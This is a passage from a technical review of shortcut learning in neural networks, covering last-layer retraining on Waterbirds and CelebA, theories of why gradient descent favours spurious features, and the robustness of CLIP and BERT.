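Rosenfeld and colleagues call their own procedure cheating because it uses labelled examples from the test environment, which nobody has in real domain generalisation. The procedure shows that a good last layer exists for these features, but not how to find it without those labels. Their practical proposal standardises the features of each environment, then fits one linear classifier to all the environments together. It did as well as or better than earlier methods.

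### How much came from pretraining?

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, before they were trained on biased images. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these two sources of features.

| Feature extractor | Waterbirds, before retraining | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before retraining | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased data | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
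| Biased data only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | n/a | 88.7% | n/a | 73.1% |

These are worst-group accuracies. On Waterbirds, training on the biased data added only about four points to ImageNet pretraining alone. Without ImageNet pretraining, the retrained network was barely better than guessing, though 4,795 images may be too few to learn to recognise birds. The success of last-layer retraining on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that *biased* training produces core features. With a larger model pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, Izmailov and colleagues reached 94.0% without training the feature extractor on Waterbirds and 94.3% with that training. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

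Gender is a weak shortcut in CelebA, so the 85.0% reached there by a network that started from random weights is less convincing evidence than it looks. Only about a quarter of the women in the training set are blond, so a rule that used gender alone would call everyone "not blond" and be right about 85% of the time. The ordinary networks averaged over 95%, so they must have learned something about hair.

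The choice of starting model mattered more than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each dataset, Waterbirds and CelebA, and those with higher i.i.d. accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. With ordinary training followed by DFR, the best worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. The relationship also held for satellite images but not for chest X-rays, where retraining the last layer often brought little improvement.

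### Decoding as the bias approaches 100%

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training a small convolutional network from random weights and raising the bias in steps. They used a five-class version of Coloured MNIST, in which each class is a pair of digits with its own typical colour.

| Bias strength | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
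| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without colour bias scored 94.5%. At a bias strength of 95%, the biased network's features were therefore nearly as good as unbiased ones, although the network itself misclassified most of the worst group. Even at 100%, where every training image followed the colour rule, the retrained layer scored far above the 20% expected from guessing.

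However, researchers can sometimes decode a feature better than chance even if training didn't produce it. An extractor with random weights preserves much of the information in its input, and a linear classifier can tell handwritten digits apart fairly well from the raw pixels. To show that training produced a feature, researchers have to decode it better than they could from an untrained network or one trained on a task where the feature doesn't help. The Coloured MNIST results don't include this comparison.

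Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images like the stacked digits and photographs of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one. The bottom half, which defined the correct label, showed another digit (seven or nine), a piece of clothing (coat or dress), or a vehicle (car or truck), depending on the version. They trained a 20-layer network from random weights on each version. At bias strengths of 95% and 99%, the bottom half could be decoded from the network almost as easily as from one trained without the top digits.

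At 100%, the networks' own answers followed the top digit completely, and worst-group accuracy was zero. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the top digits alone and tried to decode the bottom half from them. Decoding was 92.5% accurate for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. The networks trained on whole images did clearly better only for digits, at about 99%. For clothing and vehicles they did about as well as the comparison networks, so their decoding accuracy is not evidence that they had learned to recognise a coat or a truck.

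Kirichenko and colleagues write that even in these hardest cases the networks represent information about the complex feature. That is true, but for clothing and vehicles, a network that learned only the shortcut represents about as much of this information. They are more careful in their summary of the experiments, where they write that the core feature is easy to decode if the bias is below 100% or if the two features differ less in complexity than digits and vehicles do.

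This largely removes the apparent conflict with Shah and colleagues, who found that replacing the photographs left their networks' output unchanged. The output would also have stayed the same if the extractor had computed "car" or "truck" perfectly and the last layer had given that feature a weight of zero. Shah and colleagues also trained at a bias strength of 100%, where Kirichenko and colleagues found no sign that the network had learned the vehicles either.

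Hermann and Lampinen had already measured decodability before and after training, and in some of their experiments the hard feature really was missing. A linear classifier decoded the easy feature from an untrained network with about 75% accuracy (chance is 50%) but could not decode the hard one at all. The hard feature was still difficult to decode after the network was trained on data in which the easy feature was more predictive. A decoder with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, did little better than a linear one, so the feature wasn't merely stored in a form that a linear decoder can't read. The networks themselves were trained on only 256 examples, which may be one reason they learned so little about the hard feature.

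Theoretical work also finds cases where small networks fail to learn the core feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer convolutional network can quickly learn a spurious feature while its weights for the core feature hardly change. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) write that the assumption behind DFR still has no theoretical justification. They prove that the shortcut suppresses the core feature when the share of minority examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow larger. They also have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns both features, in separate subnetworks, if that share stays constant. This agrees with the result on stacked images, where a 1% minority was enough to make the core feature decodable.

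### Is the last layer the whole problem?

Texture bias is a clear case in which retraining the last layer is not enough. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and retrained its last layer on the repainted images of Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network on the same images, which raised the share to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

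Reweighting can also fail if single outputs of the extractor respond to both features, because the last layer can change the weight of such an output but can't remove one feature from it. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) looked for such outputs in networks trained to recognise skin cancer. Nearly half of the benign images in their dataset show coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant images do. After DFR, 96% of the weights in the last layer were zero. Heatmaps suggested that some of the discarded outputs responded only to patches and some of the remaining ones only to the lesion. But DFR had also kept outputs that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

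The accuracies in this experiment are harder to interpret. DFR raised accuracy on malignant images without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign images without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training, so a last layer trained on equal numbers of each would classify more lesions as malignant even if patches had played no role. The dataset also had no malignant images with patches, so Le and colleagues made some by pasting patches on. The ordinary network scored 65.0% on these and 64.4% on malignant images without patches, so the pasted patches evidently did little to lower its accuracy. The heatmaps are stronger evidence for mixed outputs, although Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other datasets.

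*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) argues that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. In such cases, retraining only the last layer can't recover a useful feature that the network computed earlier. Hameed and colleagues trained a new classifier on features selected from all the layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

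Improving the extractor can add to the gains from retraining. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) keeps the extractor frozen and trains a new classifier along with a small attention module that learns how much weight to give each part of the image. The paper also applied this method and DFR to a network trained with an objective meant to improve its features, and found that such training and the later retraining complement each other. This implies that the last layer is not the whole problem, since better features would otherwise bring no further benefit.

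*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) argues for changing the features themselves. In its experiments with coloured digits, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the features carried more information about colour than about the digit, even if they carried a lot about the digit. This is compatible with DFR, which can recover the digit as long as the features contain that information. It also suggests that ordinary training fails because biased data does little to make the last layer favour the digit over a colour that is easier to read.

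### Who supplies the balanced data?

DFR needs a set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't work, and assembling one usually requires knowing the shortcut. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how far engineers can relax this requirement. Using only a quarter of the minority examples in a balanced set gave, on average, 67% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that the full set gave. For CelebA, that meant using 23 images of blond men instead of 92.

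They then balanced only the classes, which requires no knowledge of the spurious feature. They also tried SELF, which compares the finished network with a copy saved earlier in training and selects the held-out examples on which the two disagree most. Like early mistakes, these disagreements include an unusually large share of minority examples. A person labels the class of each selected example, sometimes as few as 20 in total, and the engineer adjusts the last layer to fit them.

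| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, classes balanced | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

These are worst-group accuracies, and the CivilComments scores use broader groups than the earlier table. Balancing the classes was enough on Waterbirds because its validation set already has half of each kind of bird on each background. On CelebA, where blond men remain rare after balancing, class balancing scored 13 points below DFR. SELF closed most of that gap, but LaBonte and colleagues still used a small set of group labels to choose its settings.

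One of their procedures used no group labels. They trained a network on 95% of the training data and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, balancing only the classes in both steps. Compared with class-balanced ERM on all the data, worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points on three of the datasets and fell on MultiNLI. The held-out 5% was as biased as the rest, and the researchers couldn't explain the improvement. Part of the reason may be that the extractor hadn't already fitted the held-out examples, which is the reason Kirichenko and colleagues gave for using new ones.

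LaBonte and colleagues also found that choosing the examples for SELF at random worked surprisingly well, reaching 80.2% on CelebA and 80.5% on CivilComments. They conclude that group balance alone doesn't explain why last-layer retraining works.

As with Just Train Twice, an engineer without group labels can't easily check whether these less demanding procedures worked. Even an engineer who knows the shortcut may struggle to assemble a balanced set. For collapsed lungs, the set would need enough patients who have the condition but no chest drain. If every available image fits the shortcut, the engineer can't build a balanced set from them, however good the network's features are.

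## Why gradient descent favours the shortcut: explanations from 2020 to 2026

When the core feature determines the label and some training examples contradict the shortcut, relying on the core feature gives a lower training loss than relying on the shortcut. Yet ordinary training can still produce a network that relies mostly on the shortcut. Since 2020 researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly as theorems about linear models or small networks. Many of these explanations depend on how the loss behaves on examples that the network already classifies correctly.

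Suppose two classes have the labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the network answers with the sign of its output f(x). The margin of an example is m = y × f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident. The usual loss for two classes, the logistic loss, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). At each step of gradient descent, an example pulls on the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss, which has the size

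1/(1 + eᵐ).

At the start of training the margins are close to 0, so every example has a pull of 0.5. If an easy feature then raises the margin of the majority examples to 4, their pull falls to 0.018. These examples also contain the core feature, but they now strengthen the weights that detect it about 28 times less than they did at the start.

The minority examples partly make up for this. The easy feature lowers their margin to −4, so each has a pull of 0.982 against the shortcut. With a bias strength of p, a network that uses only the shortcut settles where the pulls of the two groups balance, at a majority margin of log(p/(1 − p)). The average pull towards the core feature is then 2p(1 − p). At a bias strength of 95% this is 0.095, about a fifth of its starting value, and at 99.9% it is 0.002. A network with enough weights can remove even this weak signal by memorising the minority examples.

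### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this effect gradient starvation. In their model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network learns the rarer feature slowly because learning the common one has already shrunk the gradients from the examples that contain both.

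Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the term in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose output changes almost linearly with its weights, and a small penalty on weight size.

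They also showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden units, trained on points in a plane. When separating the two classes required a curved boundary, the network used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, after which the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several kinds of regularisation did not bring back the curved boundary.

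Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the output, (c/2) × f(x)². The gradient from an example then reaches zero at a moderate margin, about 1.6 if c is 0.1, and reverses beyond it. Making the shortcut ever stronger therefore no longer keeps lowering the loss on the majority examples.

On the two-colour version of Coloured MNIST, with both training environments pooled, ordinary training scored 23.7% on the reversed test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. Invariant risk minimisation, which requires each image's environment label, scored 67.1%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. On images with colour but no digit, it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4%, so both relied on colour there. On whole images, the network trained with spectral decoupling usually responded more strongly to the digit than to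 colour.

This result is weaker evidence for gradient starvation than it seems. The best rule for the pooled training data follows colour and scores 85%, but the network with spectral decoupling scored only 70.0% in training. The penalty therefore led the network to a rule that was worse for the training data but suited the test. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test environment to choose the penalty's strength, as they did for the other methods. They present the result only as a sign that the penalty can control which features a network uses.

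Their test on CelebA is closer to a real problem, because hair colour does determine the label. A variant of the penalty with four settings, two for each class, raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 87.8%.

Gradient starvation is also useful when the strong feature still works on the test data, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A student who learns to follow the arrows has no further mistakes to learn from, even though the book contains everything needed to learn chess.

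### Failure on easy tasks

Gradient starvation depends on one feature being stronger than the other. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the simplest setting in which models still fail. They considered tasks where a linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from the core feature alone. The spurious feature in these tasks has only two values, is a separate input, and is independent of the core feature within each class.

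In the simplest such task, the core input equals the label and the spurious input is +1 or −1. A linear classifier with weights w_core and w_sp gives the majority examples a margin of w_core + w_sp and the minority examples a margin of w_core − w_sp. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, long training with the logistic loss moves the weights towards the direction of the *max-margin* classifier, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here the max-margin classifier has w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0, so it ignores the spurious feature at any bias strength below 100%.

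Real data differ from this example in a way that Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. When they trained max-margin classifiers on the core features of handwritten digits, the weights needed grew with the number of examples. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult digits. The minority group is small, so a classifier needs much smaller core weights to separate the classes within it than to separate them across the whole dataset. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for most of the majority and adds just enough of the core feature to classify the minority correctly.

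Their theorem puts limits on this reliance. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature has the values +1 and −1, then

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, w_sp is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 into a mistake. If r is 0.9, w_sp is at most 0.11. A stronger bias leaves fewer minority examples, which lowers r. This explains why reliance on the spurious feature grows with the bias even though the core feature remains perfectly predictive.

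Without a geometric skew, a classifier may still rely on the spurious feature for a long time because gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. In the simplest task at a bias strength of 95%, the first step increases w_sp by 0.9 times as much as it increases w_core. With the loss e⁻ᵐ, which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, w_sp soon settles near 1.47 while w_core grows with the logarithm of training time. The ratio of w_sp to w_core is about 0.24 after 1,000 units of time and 0.11 after a million.

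In this example w_core always stays larger than w_sp, so the classifier makes no mistakes even on a reversed test. Its remaining reliance on the spurious feature causes errors only if something else changes, for instance if that feature is much stronger in the test than in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two skews in neural networks by duplicating training examples. They first built an unbiased dataset from two copies of each image, adding a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the examples in which it agreed until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the statistical skew. Both a fully connected network trained on digits and a deep convolutional network trained on small photographs became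 more vulnerable to changes in the feature after the duplication.

The geometric explanation also covers a failure in which the obvious cue doesn't predict the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test photographs green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They trace the drop to a hidden correlation between the animal and a particular difference between two colour channels. A dataset audit like the one described earlier would give the tint a utility of zero and not flag it.

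### Memorising the minority

A classifier can also handle the minority examples by memorising them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues connected this to overparameterisation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). With more weights than examples, a network can follow the shortcut on the majority and fit each exception separately. But Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the core feature in that paper's theoretical example only partly predicts the label, so even the best classifier would use the shortcut to some extent.

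Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, removed both of these conditions. Each of their examples has 300 inputs. One equals the label, another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, so it had fewer weights than examples. The input that equals the label was enough on its own to classify every example correctly.

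The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below 40% on a reversed test in which the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time. It correctly classified about 90% of the new examples that fit the shortcut and about 30% of those that contradicted it. It had fit the training data closely, with a loss of about a billionth. But it had memorised the minority examples using the noise inputs, which didn't help it classify new ones.

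Puli and colleagues attribute the result to the preference for large margins. The core input needs a weight of 1 to give an example a margin of 1, while the shortcut, which is ten times as large, needs only 0.1. The shortcut misclassifies the minority examples, but weights on the noise inputs can correct these errors. Noise weights built from the minority examples raise those examples' margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs, d. They disturb the majority examples' margins only in proportion to √d, because the random contributions mostly cancel. When there are many noise inputs and few minority examples, using the shortcut and memorising the minority examples therefore achieves the same margin with smaller weights than using the core input.

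They prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority is small enough, there are enough noise inputs, and the shortcut is large enough. The classifier's accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The theorem covers some cases with fewer weights than training examples, but it still requires many more weights than minority examples. It is therefore consistent with the explanation from overparameterisation, since a model only needs enough spare weights to memorise the minority examples.

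The theorem may not explain the paper's experiment. It requires d to be at least C × k × log(3n), where k is the number of minority examples, n is the number of training examples, and C is an unspecified constant. In the experiment, k is about 100 and n is 1,000, so k × log(3n) is about 800, while d is only 300. The theorem therefore applies only if C is below about 0.4. The classifier may instead have relied on the shortcut because it was still far from the max-margin solution, which would make the experiment a case of statistical skew.

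### Equal margins in place of large ones

A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example in this task the same margin. Conversely, Puli and colleagues prove that if the data has more examples than input features, a linear classifier that gives every training example exactly the same positive margin uses only the core feature. They therefore propose losses that favour equal margins. One follows the logistic loss until the margin m reaches a threshold u, then replaces m with 2u − m, so that the loss rises again. Another is spectral decoupling, which they adopt for a different reason from Pezeshki and colleagues.

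The table gives worst-group accuracies from their tests on real data. The researchers tuned each method using either group labels in the validation set or class labels alone.

| Method | Waterbirds, group labels | Waterbirds, class labels | CelebA, group labels | CelebA, class labels | CivilComments, group labels | CivilComments, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 69.1% | 72.8% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
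| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.3% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Loss that rises past a threshold | 75.9% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 76.7% | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 78.7% | 81.4% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 67.8% |

The losses that control margins beat ordinary training on every dataset and kept most of their advantage without group labels. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the two runs of ordinary training on CelebA differed widely. There is also room for improvement on Waterbirds, where retraining the last layer on balanced data gave worst-group accuracies above 90%, though it needed group labels.

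These results don't show which theory is right, because gradient starvation and the preference for large margins both predict that penalising large outputs will help. Puli and colleagues argue against gradient starvation by noting that spectral decoupling works on their linear example, even though the example violates an assumption in the gradient starvation proof. That shows the proof is too narrow, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism, since the majority examples in their task also contribute less to the gradient once the shortcut has raised their margins.

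The two groups also define "margin" differently, which is why they appear to disagree about whether large margins are good. Pezeshki and colleagues mean how much an input must change to alter the network's answer. They report that spectral decoupling increases this margin. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under deliberately misleading perturbations from 30.1% to 67.7%. Puli and colleagues mean the size of the output relative to the weights. A network can have a large margin in this sense and a small one in the other.

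Puli and colleagues also try to explain why ordinary training depends so much on its settings. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and the penalty on weights moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. In the best run, the majority and minority losses stayed close together at about 0.4. In a run with a lower learning rate, the minority loss was higher. They suggest that a larger learning rate and weight penalty make training unstable enough to keep the margins from growing. The loss curves fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't vary the margins independently of the settings' other effects.

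### A network that has to learn its features

In the theorems on skews and margins, the model receives the features as inputs and only has to weight them, and the theorem on gradient starvation treats a network's features as fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a network that has to construct the core feature. Each example has d values, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ. The other values are random.

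The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Training adjusts both sets of weights and draws new examples at every step, so the network can't lower its loss by memorising a fixed set of exceptions.

The analysis divides training into three phases. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. In the second, the two weights strengthen each other, so the shortcut weight grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar exponential rate, but the initial push on them is weaker by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of the second phase, the network's answer follows the shortcut on almost every input.

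The last phase takes up most of the training. The majority examples now have large margins, so they contribute little to the gradient. This slows the growth of the shortcut and slows the XOR weights even more, so that they stay close to their random starting size. The theorem by Shah and colleagues covered only the start of training, and Puli and colleagues object that an early preference doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. The slow growth of the XOR weights in this last phase explains that failure.

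LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples. A randomised test contains equal numbers of both, so the network scores about 50%, which is chance, even though it follows the shortcut on almost every example. If the shortcut had carried no information about the label, a similar network would have learned XOR by the same stage of training.

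The most important condition is that the minority share λ must shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs. This threshold falls slowly, from 0.14 with a thousand inputs to 0.07 with a million, but λ has to be far below it. Because the theorem holds only in the limit, it doesn't give a minority share that would be too small for a particular network. The theorem also requires small starting weights, large batches and a sufficiently wide hidden layer, and it covers a limited period of training. The paper's statement that the shortcut "inevitably dominates" is true for that period, but the theorem doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

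There is evidence that, with a constant minority share, the shortcut first grows too strong and the minority examples then push it back towards the balance calculated at the start of this section. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, the shortcut dominated when the minority share was 10%. With larger shares, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. In larger simulated networks, accuracy eventually reached 100% in both groups.

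LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised version with a single neuron. Once the shortcut has reached its balance, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

The rate is 0.28 when the minority share is 5% and 0.014 when it is 0.1%, so learning takes about 20 times as long at the smaller share. On this account, a strong bias delays learning of the core feature but doesn't prevent it, and a network that seems to have ignored the feature may have stopped training too early. The calculation leaves out how the growing XOR weight affects the margins, and nobody has yet proved the result for a whole network.

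Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn the shortcut first. The analysis of the early phases supports this assumption, even when the minority group makes up a constant share of the data. It also implies that the first network must train until it relies mainly on the shortcut, because before then its mistakes may have little to do with the minority group.

Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has learned both features. LaBonte and Muthukumar write that the separate groups of neurons in their simulations justify this assumption, but simulations of such small networks only make it more plausible. The assumption looks doubtful under the conditions of their theorem, because the XOR weights have barely grown and a new last layer would have little to use.

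### Noise in the training steps

Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, treating each training example as a player that pushes the network towards either the core or the shortcut feature. A player's payoff is the drop in its own loss. Players gradually switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff, with occasional random changes. In this model, all the players end up choosing the shortcut if each training step uses the whole dataset, and the core feature if each step uses a small random batch. In a mixed batch, the payoffs depend on which players it contains, and this randomness can move the population away from the shortcut.

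The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, and it uses squared error instead of the logistic loss. The experiment on Coloured MNIST gives it modest support. At a bias strength of 90%, training on the whole dataset at each step gave 97.1% accuracy on an i.i.d. test, and training in batches of 128 gave 98.1%. A rule based on colour alone would score 90%, so both networks had learned a lot about the digits. The researchers also compared how individual examples affected the weights after training. These effects grouped the examples mainly by colour in the network trained on the whole dataset at each step, and mainly by digit in the network trained in batches.

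LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem also concerns training in random batches, but there training favours the shortcut. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the theorem requires very large batches, in which random differences between batches mostly average out. Repeating the XOR simulations with small batches would test whether noise speeds up learning of the core feature, as the game-theoretic account predicts.

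### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations predict that a network relies more on the shortcut when the bias is stronger, and several predict the same when the shortcut is larger in the input. The earlier finding that networks tend to rely on amplified features therefore fits more than one explanation. The explanations make different predictions about what happens when an engineer changes the training.

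| Explanation | Much longer training on the same data | New examples at every step | Duplicating the majority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric skew, or memorisation with large margins | Reliance remains | Reliance fades as different minority examples accumulate | Final classifier doesn't change |
| Statistical skew | Reliance fades very slowly | Reliance fades very slowly | Reliance increases |
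| Delayed learning of the core feature (XOR) | Core feature appears late, unless the network memorises the exceptions first | Core feature appears late | Core feature appears later |

Gradient starvation doesn't have its own row because all three rows involve a reduced gradient from the majority examples. In the strict form that Pezeshki and colleagues proved, which assumes a penalty on the weights, the weaker feature stays suppressed even at the end of training.

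An experiment could separate the explanations by training the same network on XOR data with a 5% minority, once on a fixed dataset and once on new examples at every step. Training would have to continue well past the time the network needs to learn XOR when the data contain no shortcut. If the reversed-test score recovered only with new examples, memorisation would be the likely cause. If it recovered late in both cases, the shortcut had only delayed learning of the core feature. Duplicating the majority examples in the fixed dataset would then measure the effect of statistical skew. Researchers would also need to decode XOR from the hidden layer at each stage, and compare the result with that from an untrained network, to tell whether the feature is missing or the last layer underweights it.

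Existing results suggest that gradient descent favours the shortcut for more than one reason, as Nagarajan and colleagues concluded in 2020. Their experiments with duplicated examples show that statistical skew affects real networks. Shah and colleagues trained networks on an imperfect linear feature, and the networks memorised most of its exceptions, as the margin account would predict. Complete gradient starvation can't explain the results of last-layer retraining on Coloured MNIST, because the biased networks had learned the digits but given them too little weight.

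## Pretrained models, language models and agents, 2021 to 2026

Most of the networks in these explanations learned from one biased dataset. Many current systems, like BERT, are first pretrained on a huge and varied collection of data. This could help because the collection may contain examples that a small dataset lacks, such as cows on beaches, and because the model may already represent the core feature before it trains on biased data.

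### CLIP and the case for varied data

The best early evidence came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. Training pushed the two networks to produce similar lists of numbers for an image and its own text. To classify a photograph, an engineer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the text whose numbers best match the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

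CLIP lost less accuracy than earlier networks when the test images changed. ImageNetV2 is a second test set that researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure with small differences. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most networks trained on ImageNet score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, while CLIP scores about 6 points lower.

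More accurate networks tend to do better on both tests, so researchers correct for accuracy. They fit a curve β that predicts an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on ImageNet, and calculate

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on ImageNet).

An ordinary network scores about zero on this measure. CLIP scored well above zero on several tests, including one with sketches and one (ObjectNet) that shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles.

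Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts at test time, and the loss. To isolate the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on these images with their text, as CLIP does, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Training with captions did not improve effective robustness. Earlier work had already shown that randomly discarding training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out the number of images as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse images. The models in the caption experiment were weak (the best one scored 31.5% on ImageNet), so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect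 of captions in a highly accurate model.

In 2020 Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on tasks that included natural language inference. Pretraining improved accuracy on difficult examples, where the shortcut fails, because the models generalised from the few training examples that contradict it. When the researchers removed those few, accuracy on the difficult examples fell sharply, so pretrained models still needed some counterexamples in their training data.

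### Animals in unusual places

The tests that made CLIP look robust change many things at once, and researchers had designed most of them around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test around CLIP's own weaknesses. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which CLIP was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the hard group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal and about 13,000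 photographs.

The version of CLIP that the researchers used for selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table shows the overall accuracy of several versions, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Network size increases from B/32 to L/14 to bigG/14.

| Image network | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
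|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

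The first row exaggerates the problem, because the researchers picked the groups on which that version did best and worst. They didn't use the other versions' results to pick the groups, and those versions' accuracy still fell by 9 to 24 points.

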